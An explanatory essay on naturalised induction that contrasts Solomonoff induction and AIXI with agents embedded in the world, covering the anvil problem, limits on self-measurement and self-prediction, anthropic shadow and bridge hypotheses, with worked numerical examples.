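# Naturalised induction: how an agent inside the world can learn about itself by experimenting on other physical processes

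## Agents outside the world and agents inside it

In naturalised induction, an agent learns from evidence using hypotheses about a world that contains the agent itself, including the physical process that carries out its thinking. People do this easily. Someone who has never had a general anaesthetic still expects to lose consciousness under one, because other people do and her brain is an organ like theirs. The best-developed mathematical theories of learning don't account for this inference, because they describe a learner that takes in data from the world and sends actions back but is not part of that world.

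Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that works on the theory of advanced AI, argued in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) that the omission matters. He claimed that an agent can learn about changes to its own mind by experimenting on people, animals and simulated brains, but that AIXI, a much-studied ideal of a learning machine, cannot. AIXI builds on an older theory of prediction.

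### Induction over programs

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff published the theory in 1964. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes it as a game between an agent and an environment. On every turn, the environment emits one bit, a 0 or a 1, and the agent gives a probability for the next one. The environment can be anything that a computer program could produce, so the agent's hypothesis space, the set of explanations to which it gives some prior probability, contains every program.

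The Solomonoff prior gives a program of length *n* bits a weight of about 2 to the power of minus *n*, so each extra bit halves the weight. This formalises Ockham's razor by favouring shorter explanations. There are exponentially more long programs than short ones, so each long one gets a smaller share of the probability. The agent learns by eliminating programs whose output disagrees with what it observes, then scaling up the weights of the remaining programs in proportion so that they sum to one.

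Suppose there are only three candidate programs, 10, 12 and 15 bits long, and all three have correctly printed the four bits seen so far. Their predictions for the fifth bit differ, and it turns out to be a 1.

| Program | Length | Prior weight | Share before the fifth bit | Its fifth bit | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 78% | 0 | 0% |
| B | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 20% | 1 | 89% |
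| C | 15 bits | 1/32,768 | 2% | 1 | 11% |

The observation refutes A, which had the most weight. B and C both printed the right bit, so B still has eight times the weight of C. If B prints a 1 next and C prints a 0, the agent expects a 1 with probability 8/9. When two hypotheses agree on everything observed so far, only their lengths determine their relative weight, and much of the later dispute about AIXI depends on this fact.

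The real procedure runs over infinitely many programs, and no computer can carry it out. Some programs run forever without printing another bit, and no general method can identify them in advance. The procedure still has strong guarantees as a standard of good prediction. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if any computable probability distribution generates the data, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of what is missing from theories of rational agents, explains a related bound by treating each hypothesis as an expert whom the agent trusts to some degree. The agent's total logarithmic loss can exceed an expert's by at most the logarithm of one over the agent's initial trust in that expert. In the example, an agent that started with C at its full prior weight of 1/32,768 can never fall more than 15 bits behind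 C, however long the game lasts. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) use results of this kind in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* to defend Solomonoff induction as a formal framework for inductive reasoning in general.

One weakness is that a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. A 10-bit program for one universal machine (a machine that can run any program) may need many more bits on another. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that one can choose the machine so that the prior becomes "dogmatic", giving one chosen environment a very high weight from the start. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) treats this dependence as a sign of the larger mistake of attributing intelligence to software in isolation from whatever interprets it. The choice of machine matters less for self-knowledge, because the programs describe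 a source of data outside the learner whichever machine one picks.

### AIXI

Solomonoff's agent only observes. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended it to an agent that also acts, which he called AIXI. Its hypotheses are still programs, but they now take AIXI's actions as input and return percepts as output. A percept consists of an observation and a number called the reward. In each cycle, AIXI receives a percept, deletes the programs that would have produced a different one, and rescales the weights of the rest. It then takes an action, and the environment returns a new percept.

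To choose an action, AIXI looks ahead to a fixed horizon. It works out how much reward each possible course of action would bring under each surviving program, weights the results by the programs' probabilities, and takes the first step of the best course. Demski and Garrabrant write the rule as follows:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

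Here *k* is the present step and *m* the horizon; *a*, *o* and *r* are actions, observations and rewards; *U* is the universal machine, *q* a program and ℓ(*q*) its length. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that would output this series of percepts when given this series of actions. The square brackets contain the total reward from now to the horizon. The alternating sums and maxima cover the steps in between. At each step, AIXI averages over the percepts that might arrive and assumes it will respond with the best action.

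In the three-program example, suppose B and C survive with probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9, and AIXI has one step left, in which it can press one of two buttons. The left button earns a reward of 1 if B is right, the right button earns 5 if C is right, and otherwise each earns nothing. The expected reward is 0.89 for the left button and 0.56 for the right, so AIXI presses left. If the right button instead earns 10 when C is right, its expected reward rises to 1.11 and AIXI presses it, although it will most likely get nothing.

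In the AIXI formula, the maxima at later steps represent AIXI's own future choices, and they stand outside the sum over programs. The formula therefore includes a best action by AIXI at each later step, whether a program *q* describes a quiet laboratory or a falling rock.

AIXI inherits the uncomputability of Solomonoff induction, so Hutter also defined AIXItl, a computable version that considers only programs of length at most *l* and running time at most *t* per step. AIXItl is still impractical, because the work for each step grows roughly as *t* times 2 to the power of *l*. With programs of up to 1,000 bits, that is more than 10 to the power of 300 operations.

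### The player and the game

A Cartesian agent's hypotheses place its own computation outside the world and connect the two only through fixed input and output channels. The name recalls René Descartes, who held that mind and body are distinct substances that act on one another. The standard example is AIXI, which Hutter invented. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because it adapts its actions to what it perceives but assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, the rule by which it picks those actions. They compare it to a person playing a video game who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't consider that the game might be simulating him.

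An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it is learning about, and that world can change or destroy it. Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to contrast agents outside the world with agents inside it. Alexei plays a video game and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about his own brain, and may as well treat himself as an indivisible atom. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence and has no well-defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store an exact model of it. She can reason about herself and improve herself. She consists of the same sort of parts as everything around her, and because she has parts, she can rebuild some of them and other things can break them.

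Soares invented a game in which this difference determines who wins. A box contains ten prizes and gives one to each agent that asks. An agent can also crack the box open and take all ten, but this requires a very heavy computation, which produces heat. The box has a thermometer and destroys its prizes if the agent gets too hot, so an overheated agent gets nothing, whichever action it finally chooses. A Cartesian agent can compare "ask" with "crack" as outputs, but it cannot account for the heat produced by working out which to choose, because its hypotheses do not include that computation as a physical process near the box.

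Demski and Garrabrant are concerned that AIXI gets its results by being much bigger than the environment it has to learn about. They are not criticising it for being impossible to run, since they accept that a theorist may study a machine nobody could build in order to understand machines that people can. Giving Alexei more computing power would not make him part of his environment, as Emmy is of hers.

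The best-known illustration is the anvil problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, raised against both AIXI and AIXItl. He argued that either of them, in charge of a robot body, would at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens" (quoted in the wiki entry *Anvil Problem*). The blow would smash the hardware it runs on. But AIXI's hypotheses are programs that supply percepts, and none of them describes an event that alters the computation by which AIXI chooses, so it will weigh the rewards that might follow the blow as it would for any other action. *The Problem with AIXI* argues that adding programs that halt, to represent death, would not fix this, because a program that reproduces the agent's whole history and then halts needs extra bits to specify the halt, and a shorter program that carries on will outweigh it. This is the same comparison as B against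 C, and an agent that has never died has no observation that could refute B.

Yudkowsky's claim that AIXI "will" drop the anvil is stronger than the argument supports, because what AIXI does depends on what it has learned by then and which rewards it expects. Wyeth and Hutter speak of "commonly asserted" failures and try to prove some of them for a variant of AIXI, which suggests that the case had been informal until then. In the mathematics they use, the probabilities of the possible next symbols may add up to less than one, and the shortfall represents the chance that the interaction stops. AIXI can therefore give some probability to its percepts ending, but it cannot represent the reason they would end, which is that the object under the anvil is the thing making the choice.

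### Naturalised induction as an open problem

Bensinger called what AIXI lacks "naturalised induction" in a series of posts presenting Yudkowsky's arguments and some of his own. Bensinger (2014) defined it as the open problem of building an algorithm that generalises accurately from data and treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as "reducible to its physical posits". An agent's physical posits are the things that exist according to its theory of the world. If these are atoms, then the agent's seeing, remembering and calculating must also be things that atoms do, and whatever can disturb atoms can disturb these processes. Such an agent also needs bridge hypotheses, which are revisable beliefs about which physical states correspond to which of its experiences or computations.

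The problem is hard to state formally, let alone solve. In 2015 Soares tried to state it as precisely as Solomonoff had stated the original induction problem, but could not settle which environments to include. Scoring an agent against all programs makes little sense, since almost none of them contain the agent, and nobody has satisfactorily defined what it means for a program to "embed" an algorithm. The set of environments must also include the real world, even if current physics turns out to be as incomplete as Newton's. It is also unclear what should count as success. An embedded agent can build itself a new sensor or rearrange its surroundings to make them easier to predict, and Solomonoff's scoring rule doesn't account for either. Defining a simplicity prior over "possible realities" would take further work.

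Soares points out that an inductor that considers only programs running for at most *t* steps per turn will itself need more than *t* steps, and so will any world that contains it. The inductor therefore gives zero probability to every world in which it exists.

By 2019 the emphasis had shifted a little. Demski and Garrabrant, without mentioning reduction to physics, describe naturalised induction as the problem that an agent "must incorporate its model of itself into its world-model". They list it beside related problems, such as reasoning about logical facts one has not yet worked out. An agent that combines the two models can use what it learns about itself to correct its picture of the world, and vice versa. Its self-model will have to be rough, because an agent cannot contain a complete copy of itself.

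In the dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, a defender of AIXI objects that people are also bad at predicting the effects of changes to themselves that they have never tried. Bensinger grants this for a hallucinogen he has never taken, but replies that as a naturalist he has "predictive resources unavailable to the Cartesian". He can experiment on other physical processes, such as humans, mice and computers that simulate brains, and infer what the drug does to their experience. Because he thinks he is similar to them, he can then draw conclusions about his own experience.

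## What an agent cannot learn by examining only itself

An agent can always study its own mind directly, but Bensinger's naturalist also experiments on mice and other people. One reason is that some experiments are too dangerous to try on oneself. Self-examination also has limits that no amount of care or courage would overcome. Surrogates, the other physical processes on which an agent experiments, help with some of these limits much more than with others.

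### Fitting a model of oneself inside oneself

The simplest limit is size. An embedded agent's model of itself has to be rough because a complete one would be as big as the whole agent, as Demski and Garrabrant point out. The agent also needs room for other things, such as the parts that use the model.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 bits of memory and uses 900 of them to store a description of its entire memory. The memory can be in 2^1000 states, but 900 bits can hold only 2^900 different descriptions, so each description must stand for 2^100 states on average. If the agent adds another 1,000 bits and uses them all for the description, it is still 100 bits short, because the description must also cover the new bits.

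Svozil (2016), however, proves in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* that a deterministic system capable of universal computation can contain a complete description of itself. The proof uses the recursion theorem, which applies to programs that are each described by a number. According to the theorem, for any computable procedure that turns one program's number into another's, some program behaves exactly like the program the procedure turns it into. One such procedure turns each number *y* into the number of a program that prints *y* whatever its input. For this procedure, the theorem implies that some program, with number *n*, behaves like the program that prints *n*, and so prints its own description.

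The two results are compatible because Svozil's program prints its code, which stays the same while it runs, whereas the picture in the 1,000-bit example was of the memory's momentary contents, which keep changing and which a short code can make very complicated. Even an agent that has its full code cannot predict everything it will do, because no general method can identify the programs that run forever. Svozil adds that inferring a machine's description from observations is a separate problem, which no algorithm solves in general. Similarly, Demski and Garrabrant note that a small agent might know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions, but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. They call this logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what one's own beliefs imply.

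Observing another system reduces the size limit but doesn't remove it, because a complete model of somebody else's brain wouldn't fit into a human brain either. But the agent doesn't have to store or simulate the surrogate. It can give the surrogate the drug, let the surrogate's own neurons produce the result, and record only that result. An anaesthetist who has put a thousand patients to sleep has learned a short rule about the brain without mapping its tens of billions of neurons. She could have learned the rule by dosing herself, which also takes little storage, but then she would have had to undergo the change she wanted to predict.

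### Breuer's theorem

A second limit applies even to an agent with unlimited storage. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. The result holds for both classical and quantum systems, whether they evolve deterministically or randomly.

Imagine a sealed box containing a coin, which shows heads or tails, and an observer, which is a dial with two positions, 0 and 1. The box has four possible states, but the dial has only two positions with which to indicate them. Suppose a mechanism turns the dial to 1 when the coin shows heads and to 0 when it shows tails. As long as the mechanism works, the dial is a reliable guide to the coin. But if the mechanism jammed with the dial at 1, the dial would stay there even when the coin showed tails, so its position alone can't distinguish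 that state of the box from the one where the coin shows heads.

Counting is enough in this example. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) applies the same reasoning to classical systems in general, where the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (independent ways of varying) than the whole. Counting would not settle the matter for infinite systems, because an infinite collection can be paired one to one with a part of itself, as the whole numbers can with the even numbers. The proof instead uses the observer's state being part of the state it is trying to read. Here *s* is a state of the whole system, and R(*s*), the "restriction" of *s*, is the observer's state when the whole is in *s*.

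1. The whole contains something besides the observer, so there are two different states of the whole, *s* and *t*, that leave the observer in the same state: R(*s*) = R(*t*).
2. The observer infers the state of the whole from its own state. A consistent inference can only pick out states of the whole in which the observer is in the very state from which it is inferring.
3. Suppose the observer could distinguish every state of the whole. Some state of the observer would then indicate *s* and nothing else, and by step 2 that state must be R(*s*). By the same reasoning, R(*t*) indicates *t* and nothing else.
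4. But R(*s*) and R(*t*) are one state, and it cannot indicate *s* alone and also *t* alone. So the observer cannot distinguish every state.

Step 2 does not apply to an outside observer, because its own state is not part of *s* or *t*, so the two can affect it differently. For example, a dial beside the box with four positions can have one for each state of the box. (In quantum mechanics, an outsider generally cannot determine an unknown state from a single system, but for other reasons.) But the outsider has the original problem with the larger system made up of the box and itself. *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (2012) treats every measurement as one part of a combined system measuring the whole.

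Adding an internal monitor doesn't help. If the box gets a second two-position dial to monitor the first, it has eight states but only four combined readings. In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) use a generic model of physical interactions to prove a theorem that severely restricts self-observation, self-representation and self-control. Giving more capabilities to a "meta-level" component that oversees the rest does not lift the restriction.

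Self-inspection also disturbs what it inspects. Svozil argues that a classical observer could make the disturbance as small as it liked, for example by using a very light pendulum to measure a very heavy one coupled to it. In quantum mechanics, the observer and the object must exchange at least one quantum, so the disturbance has a minimum size. This limit matters for describing a brain's state exactly, but hardly matters for learning whether a drug puts the brain to sleep.

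Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, reaches a conclusion close to Breuer's by a different argument. He argues that an observer cannot perfectly establish whether it is a perfect observer of some property, "either by introspection or by examining an identical system in the same state", so the result applies directly to surrogates. A second observer could check the first, but a third would have to check the second, and so on. The proof seems to have a gap. Its last step assumes that a state which correctly judges whether it observes a property well must observe that property well. An observer that observes the property badly, and correctly judges that it does, would be a counterexample, so Breuer's argument is safer to rely on.

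Breuer ruled out an agent telling *all* of its own states apart, but the agent can still learn many coarse facts about itself, and those are usually the ones it wants. The limit doesn't apply when the agent observes a separate system, so it can in principle find out more about the state of a mouse's brain than about its own. Studying the mouse reduces the limit on the agent's self-knowledge but doesn't remove it. The agent learns how brains in a certain condition respond, but finding out whether its own brain is now in that condition is subject to the same limit. A doctor could scan the agent's brain and tell it the result, but hearing the result would change the brain she had scanned.

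### Predicting one's own choice

In Breuer's case, there is a definite state of affairs that the observer fails to capture. The philosopher Jenann Ismael's *Author Response to Commentaries* distinguishes this from cases in which representing a fact helps to settle what the fact is. Her main example, presented at length in *The Open Universe*, is a computer that holds all human knowledge and will answer any question of physical fact. Someone asks it whether the answer it is about to display is "no". If it displays "no", the true answer was "yes", and if it displays "yes", the true answer was "no". The question is about an ordinary physical event, a word appearing on a screen. Any other computer could answer it truthfully, and so could this one at any other time.

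Choices raise the same difficulty. Suppose an agent must turn left or right, and somebody first announces which way it will turn. The agent's choice can depend on the announcement in four ways.

| The agent's rule | Choice if told "left" | Choice if told "right" | Announcements that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go left | Left | Left | "Left" |
| Always go right | Right | Right | "Right" |
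| Comply | Left | Right | Either |
| Defy | Right | Left | Neither |

Nobody can correctly tell the defiant agent what it will do, however much they know about it. Ismael describes a switch built on the same rule and imagines a bet that pays $10,000 for a $1 stake to anyone who predicts its output, provided the prediction is fed into the switch first. In a similar example from Demski and Garrabrant, a cartographer has to map the final route of a road while the builders look at each map and build the road to make it wrong.

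The announcement can also come from inside the agent. Suppose someone claims to have a predictor that takes the description of any program choosing between left and right, and always reports the program's choice in time. One can build a program that obtains its own description by the method Svozil uses, runs the predictor on it, and goes right if the predictor reports "left" and left if it reports "right". The claim is therefore false for at least this program.

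This is a diagonal argument, the kind Georg Cantor used to show that some infinities are larger than others. It starts with a table that lists all the programs down the side and their descriptions along the top, then reverses every entry on the diagonal, where each program is paired with its own description. The reversed diagonal differs from every row in at least one place, so no program on the list produces it. Svozil's general condition is that there must be an operation that changes every possible outcome into a different one, such as swapping left and right.

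Where outcomes vary by degrees, there may be no such operation. Published election forecasts, another of Ismael's examples, affect how people vote. Suppose a candidate's supporters grow complacent when the forecast is good, so that a forecast of *p* per cent produces a vote of 75 minus half of *p*. A forecast of 60 per cent will be wrong, because the candidate will get 45, but a forecast of 50 per cent will be right. A forecaster can thus allow for the influence of a public prediction and still be correct, unless the people it concerns respond as the defiant agent does.

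Donald MacKay, a British physicist who turned to the study of the brain, applied this kind of reasoning to free will. He was comfortable with mechanical explanations of the brain, and his lecture *Man as a Mechanism* (1960) discussed how scientists can study it as they study the heart or the kidneys. His note *Logical Indeterminacy and Freewill* (1960) assumes for argument's sake that the brain is as mechanical as a clock. Suppose a scientist examines a woman's brain and works out that she will order tea. Whatever she believes has some physical basis in her brain, so if she comes to believe the prediction, her brain is no longer in the state from which the scientist derived it. He can allow for this and look for a prediction that would be correct if she believed it, but that prediction might be incorrect if she didn't. MacKay concluded that there is no prediction of her choice that she would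 be obliged to accept regardless of what she thought of it. Until she decides, the outcome is logically indeterminate for her, even though it is settled for an onlooker who keeps silent.

One reply is that MacKay's argument holds for a complete description of her brain, because her brain changes when she acquires a belief, but need not hold for her choice. If she has ordered tea every morning for thirty years and would do so whatever anyone told her, she is like the agent that always goes left. The prediction that she will order tea is true whether or not she believes it, so she would be mistaken to reject it. The argument also gives little support to the view that free will requires the same brain to be able to choose differently in the same circumstances, since MacKay assumes that it can't. P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans took up the discussion in 1970, and MacKay returned to it in 1973.

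Even a self-prediction that comes true can interfere with choosing. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it is certain that it will take the $5, it gives taking the $10 a probability of zero, so it has to divide zero by zero to calculate what it could expect from the $10. They also describe an agent that searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. Given enough time, it proves that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing, and so it takes the $5. What it proved is true only because it never takes the $10, since in standard logic an "if" sentence with a false first half is true.

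An exact copy would not remove the limit. Suppose the defiant agent watches a copy of itself in an identical room, sees it go left, and so goes right. The copy was a good model of the agent until the agent saw what the copy did. To keep the two alike, the copy would have to watch a copy of its own, which would have to watch another, and so on. Either the series never ends, or its last member watches nobody and so is unlike the rest. If the agent and its copy watch each other instead, each has to wait for the other to move.

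Surrogates therefore do not remove this limit, but it applies only to outcomes that depend on the agent's expectation in a way that makes the expectation false. A general anaesthetic works even on patients who are determined to stay awake, so a prediction based on other patients still holds after the next patient hears it.

### Records that end or go missing

There are also events that never enter an agent's records. A person may remember falling asleep thousands of times, but she can't remember dying, so if she waits for an example of her own death before forming an opinion about it, she will never form one. Likewise, an agent can't learn from its own records what an anvil would do to its head.

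Damage to memory is a less absolute case. An agent that survives a blow may lose its record of the blow, and its remaining memories will then make its past look safer than it was. Suppose it has had ten seizures, each with an 80 per cent chance of leaving no memory that it happened. On average the agent will remember two. If it uses memory alone to estimate how often it has seizures, it will get a figure five times too low, and searching its memory more carefully won't correct the error.

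Observing other systems removes this limit almost completely, because an observer can record deaths and seizures that the victims cannot. She can watch ten thousand people run a risk, count the deaths, and ask neighbours about seizures that the victims have forgotten. The exception is a danger that threatens the observer and all her surrogates together. Nobody can watch other humanities go extinct, so people have to estimate some extinction risks from a history in which humanity survived.

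Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that such a past is misleading. In the simplest version of their model, a catastrophe happens with probability *P*, and if it does, humanity survives with probability *Q*. Among the histories that still have people in them, the share containing a catastrophe is

$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

If *P* is 50 per cent and *Q* is 10 per cent, this share is about 9 per cent. People who estimated the probability of a catastrophe from its frequency in pasts like theirs would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The deadlier the event, the larger the error, and if nobody ever survives it, no observer's past contains it, however likely it was. The argument concerns events such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

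In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas rejects the claim of bias. The two sides disagree about whether survival is evidence of low risk. Suppose a danger always kills everyone when it strikes, and two hypotheses about its probability of striking each century, 50 per cent and 1 per cent, are initially equally likely. Humanity's chance of surviving a century is 50 per cent on the pessimistic hypothesis and 99 per cent on the optimistic one, so if humanity survives, the probability of the pessimistic hypothesis falls from 50 to 34 per cent. Someone who asks only how likely survivors are to find no past strike gets 100 per cent on both hypotheses and learns nothing. This reasoning omits the fact that survival was more likely on the optimistic hypothesis.

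It seems right for a single agent that existed before a danger to count its survival as evidence about that danger. If someone thinks they will probably die if a gun is loaded, and then hears only a click when the trigger is pulled, they have evidence that it wasn't loaded. The case of a species is harder, because an earlier catastrophe would have prevented its present members from existing, and philosophers disagree about how to reason from the fact that one exists.

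Even where survival does count, it can be weak evidence. An agent that runs a 1 per cent risk of death every day has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a hundred days, so surviving that long does little to show that the risk is absent. If ten thousand others run the same risk for one day, about a hundred of them will die, and an observer can estimate the risk fairly precisely from that day alone. For asteroid impacts, the Moon can serve as a surrogate for the Earth. It has passed through the same part of the solar system and kept many of its craters, and its record of large impacts doesn't depend on anyone there having survived them.

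## How a world-model is tied to one's own experience

An astronomer can count the Moon's craters without knowing anything about her own brain. But to predict whether a drug will make her see double or feel sleepy, she needs both a theory of brains, which describes cells and chemicals, and a bridge hypothesis, which matches physical states to experiences.

### Cai and its tiles

Bensinger explains bridge hypotheses with an imaginary agent called Cai, which receives colours in groups of four. Cai has to predict the next group after CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, where C is cyan, Y is yellow and M is magenta. Cai supposes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three cellular automaton, a grid whose tiles are white, grey or black and change shade step by step according to fixed local rules. Only the four tiles that share an edge with Cai can affect it directly, so Cai takes each group of colours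 to show the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order.

But the tiles in Cai's theory have shades, and Cai sees colours. The theory predicts nothing until Cai adds a rule for translating shades into colours. The plain rule is that black tiles look cyan, white ones yellow and grey ones magenta. The puzzle is the northern patch, which turns cyan in the third group and then goes back to yellow. Bensinger offers two explanations:

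- The translation is plain and the laws are complicated. Grey and white neighbours usually swap shades, but a white tile between a white one and a grey one turns black, and black tiles between white ones have special rules of their own.
- The laws are simple and the translation is complicated. Grey and white neighbours swap shades and nothing else ever changes, but a grey tile to the north looks cyan instead of magenta.

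Both explanations fit all sixteen colours. They differ on the corner tiles, which Cai can't see, and on what Cai will see later.

Bridges can start inside the agent, connecting an experience to the agent's own hardware, a decision to a movement, or one sense to another. An agent that can sense how much memory it is using can infer that the universe contains a copy of it with at least that much memory. People were slow to find the bridge between their experiences and their own brains. Aristotle thought that the brain cooled the blood, and anatomists learned about neurons by dissecting other people's brains.

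In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), Bensinger doubts that an agent could drop its bridge hypotheses even if it had a complete physical theory of itself, because perceptions and expectations have different functions. If Cai had perceptions but no expectations, it would see colours but never predict anything. With only expectations, it would have a picture of the world that it could never correct. If it had both but no bridge between them, it would collect data and then discard them. He thinks a physicalist can accept all this, since an agent may usefully represent a single universe in more than one way.

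### Two opposite errors

*Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) illustrates one way of getting the connection wrong with TALE-SPIN, a 1976 program that wrote stories by working out how its characters would act. In one story, Henry Ant slips and falls into a river near his friend Bill Bird, and then "Gravity drowned." The program represented Henry's fall as gravity moving Henry, so gravity had to be in the river too. Bill could rescue Henry, but the program had no information that gravity could swim or had friends who could rescue it.

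TALE-SPIN treated a law of nature as another character. An agent that treated its experiences as another kind of object would make a similar mistake. It might taste sugar and conclude that sweetness is in the sugar whether or not anyone tastes it, or try to calculate the angular momentum of the string 000110 in its own memory.

The opposite error is to treat experience as entirely separate from objects. A Cartesian agent notices that sweetness is not a physical object and acts as if no physical state could fully determine it. Such an agent could know a pill's chemistry in detail without considering that the pill might erase its memories.

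Bridges can prevent both errors, but only if the agent is neither too permissive nor too strict about which ones it allows. If it allows arbitrarily complicated bridges, it could accept that the whole universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some elaborate experience. If it requires bridges to be as simple as possible, it will favour the theory that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own mental states. The agent therefore has to judge each hypothesis about the world together with its bridge.

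### Adding up worlds and bridges

An agent that is unsure about both can give a probability to each pair of a world *w* and a bridge *b*. The probability of its data is then

$$P(\text{data}) = \sum_{w}\sum_{b} P(w)\;P(b \mid w)\;P(\text{data} \mid w, b)$$

*P*(*w*) is the prior probability of the world *w*, and *P*(*b* | *w*) is the probability of the bridge *b* given that world. The second depends on *w* because a bridge from neurons to colours makes sense only in a world with neurons. The last factor is the probability of the data given both the world and the bridge.

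Suppose Cai first gives the simple laws a probability of 80 per cent and the complicated laws 20 per cent. Under either set of laws, Cai gives the plain bridge 90 per cent and the bridge with the northern exception 10 per cent. Then the northern patch turns cyan. The simple laws with the plain bridge cannot produce this, but the other three combinations of laws and bridge all predict it.

| Laws | Bridge | Prior | Probability of the cyan patch | Prior × that probability | Share afterwards | A grey tile to the north would look |
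|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Plain | 72% | 0 | 0% | 0% | Magenta |
| Simple | With exception | 8% | 1 | 8% | 29% | Cyan |
| Complicated | Plain | 18% | 1 | 18% | 64% | Magenta |
| Complicated | With exception | 2% | 1 | 2% | 7% | Cyan |

One patch of colour has lowered the probability of the simple laws from 80 to 29 per cent. If Cai could now arrange for a grey tile to appear to its north, it should expect to see magenta with 64 per cent probability and cyan with 36. Magenta would rule out every hypothesis except the complicated laws combined with the plain bridge. Cyan would establish the exception and return the simple laws to 80 per cent, since Cai would no longer need complicated laws to explain what it saw.

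A complete bridge must also cover physical states in which the agent experiences nothing, such as Cai's tile after an anvil has landed on it. Bensinger points out that an agent can revise beliefs about its own death only while it is alive, so any correct belief it has about its death must be a prediction.

### AIXI's only bridge

AIXI has a single bridge, under which it perceives whatever the environment's program outputs. In the formula, the sum over *b* has only one term, with a probability of 1, so no observation can lead AIXI to revise the bridge.

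AIXI can still learn how cameras work. One of its programs might simulate the laws of physics and then convert part of the simulation into pixels, and this conversion largely serves as a bridge. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, argued that needing this conversion undermines the preference for simple hypotheses. The laws of physics may be short and elegant, but the rules for converting quantum fields into what a camera records are "something monstrous", and a Cartesian agent has to count their length too.

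In Kosoy's example, somebody throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel goes black. The AI could conclude that ordinary physics holds except when all the pixels are black, when a constant of nature has a different value. A physicist would reject this because the exception would have to pick out one camera from all the matter in the universe, but a Cartesian agent can describe the exception very briefly as "all the pixels are black". If the exception adds 20 bits to a program, the agent gives the longer program about a millionth of the weight of the original, which is small but still far too high.

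AIXI's fixed bridge rule matters most when something happens to AIXI itself, as in the anvil problem. Its designers could give it a more realistic rule, but if that rule were also fixed, the agent could not correct it if the designers were wrong about the hardware or the hardware changed.

### What the world is like and where one is in it

A physical hypothesis describes the world, while an indexical hypothesis is about which part of the world is oneself, and people express it with words such as "I", "here" and "now". Suppose a woman wakes in a windowless room on either the first or the ninth floor of a building. She knows everything about the building and its contents, including that a woman exactly like her has woken in an identical room on the other floor, but she doesn't know which floor she is on.

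The bridge in the formula must also supply this information. We can divide *b* into a location, which picks out the part of the world that is the agent, and a translation, which turns the states of that part into experiences. Specifying the location can take more bits than specifying the laws of physics. Picking out one place among 10³⁰ takes about 100 bits, however short the laws are.

*Naturalized induction*, a post on decision theory, treats the problem as assigning probabilities to world-models after an observation. It starts with five equally likely worlds, some of which the observation rules out. Suppose it rules out two. If the agent rescales the probabilities of the remaining three, each gets one third. But suppose one of the three contains eight agents making this observation and the other two contain one each. If the agent considers itself equally likely to be any of the ten, the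 world with eight agents gets a probability of 80 per cent. Philosophers have defended both answers, and the physical facts about the worlds do not settle which is right. Bensinger said in 2014 that indexical knowledge did not seem to be a solved problem.

### Soares's formal statement

Solomonoff's problem avoids these questions because an outsider never has to locate itself. Soares wrote that problem as a formula for scoring a predictor *A*, so that theorists could see what a naturalised version would need:

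$$SI(A) = \sum_{M} 2^{-\langle M \rangle}\, S_M(A)$$

Here *M* ranges over the programs that could be the environment, and ⟨*M*⟩ is the length of *M* in bits. *S*<sub>*M*</sub>(*A*) is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that *A* assigned to the bits that *M* then emitted. With base-2 logarithms, a predictor that assigns a probability of 8/9 to a 1 scores −0.17 if the next bit is 1 and −3.17 if it is 0.

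A naturalised formula would need a new set of environments, a new prior and a new score, and Soares had none of them. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had proposed a theory of agents embedded in space and time, but it requires someone to supply a probability distribution that already expresses what to believe about the environment. Soares therefore thought the theory explained little about induction.

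He also needed a rule for deciding when a world contains an algorithm. This embedding rule is the theorist's counterpart of the agent's bridge, and it can go wrong in the same ways. If the rule is too permissive, Bensinger's apricot contains every algorithm. If it is too strict, an algorithm might count as present when it runs on one kind of computer but not when it runs on another.

When Soares presented his report online, a reader asked whether the agent in his prize-box game could use ordinary inputs, from sensors that measure the heat of its own hardware, to learn which actions make it hot. Soares answered that Hutter's framework has no channel that carries heat from the agent to the environment. With such a channel, an agent that does well on Hutter's kind of problem might win the game. But the proof that it does well assumes that it affects the world only through the actions it outputs,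 which is false in the game. Soares added that AIXItl would almost certainly lose because it cannot consider computing less for a few steps. He thought progress would mean finding a set of universes and an embedding rule with which to test agents on problems where their physical bodies matter.

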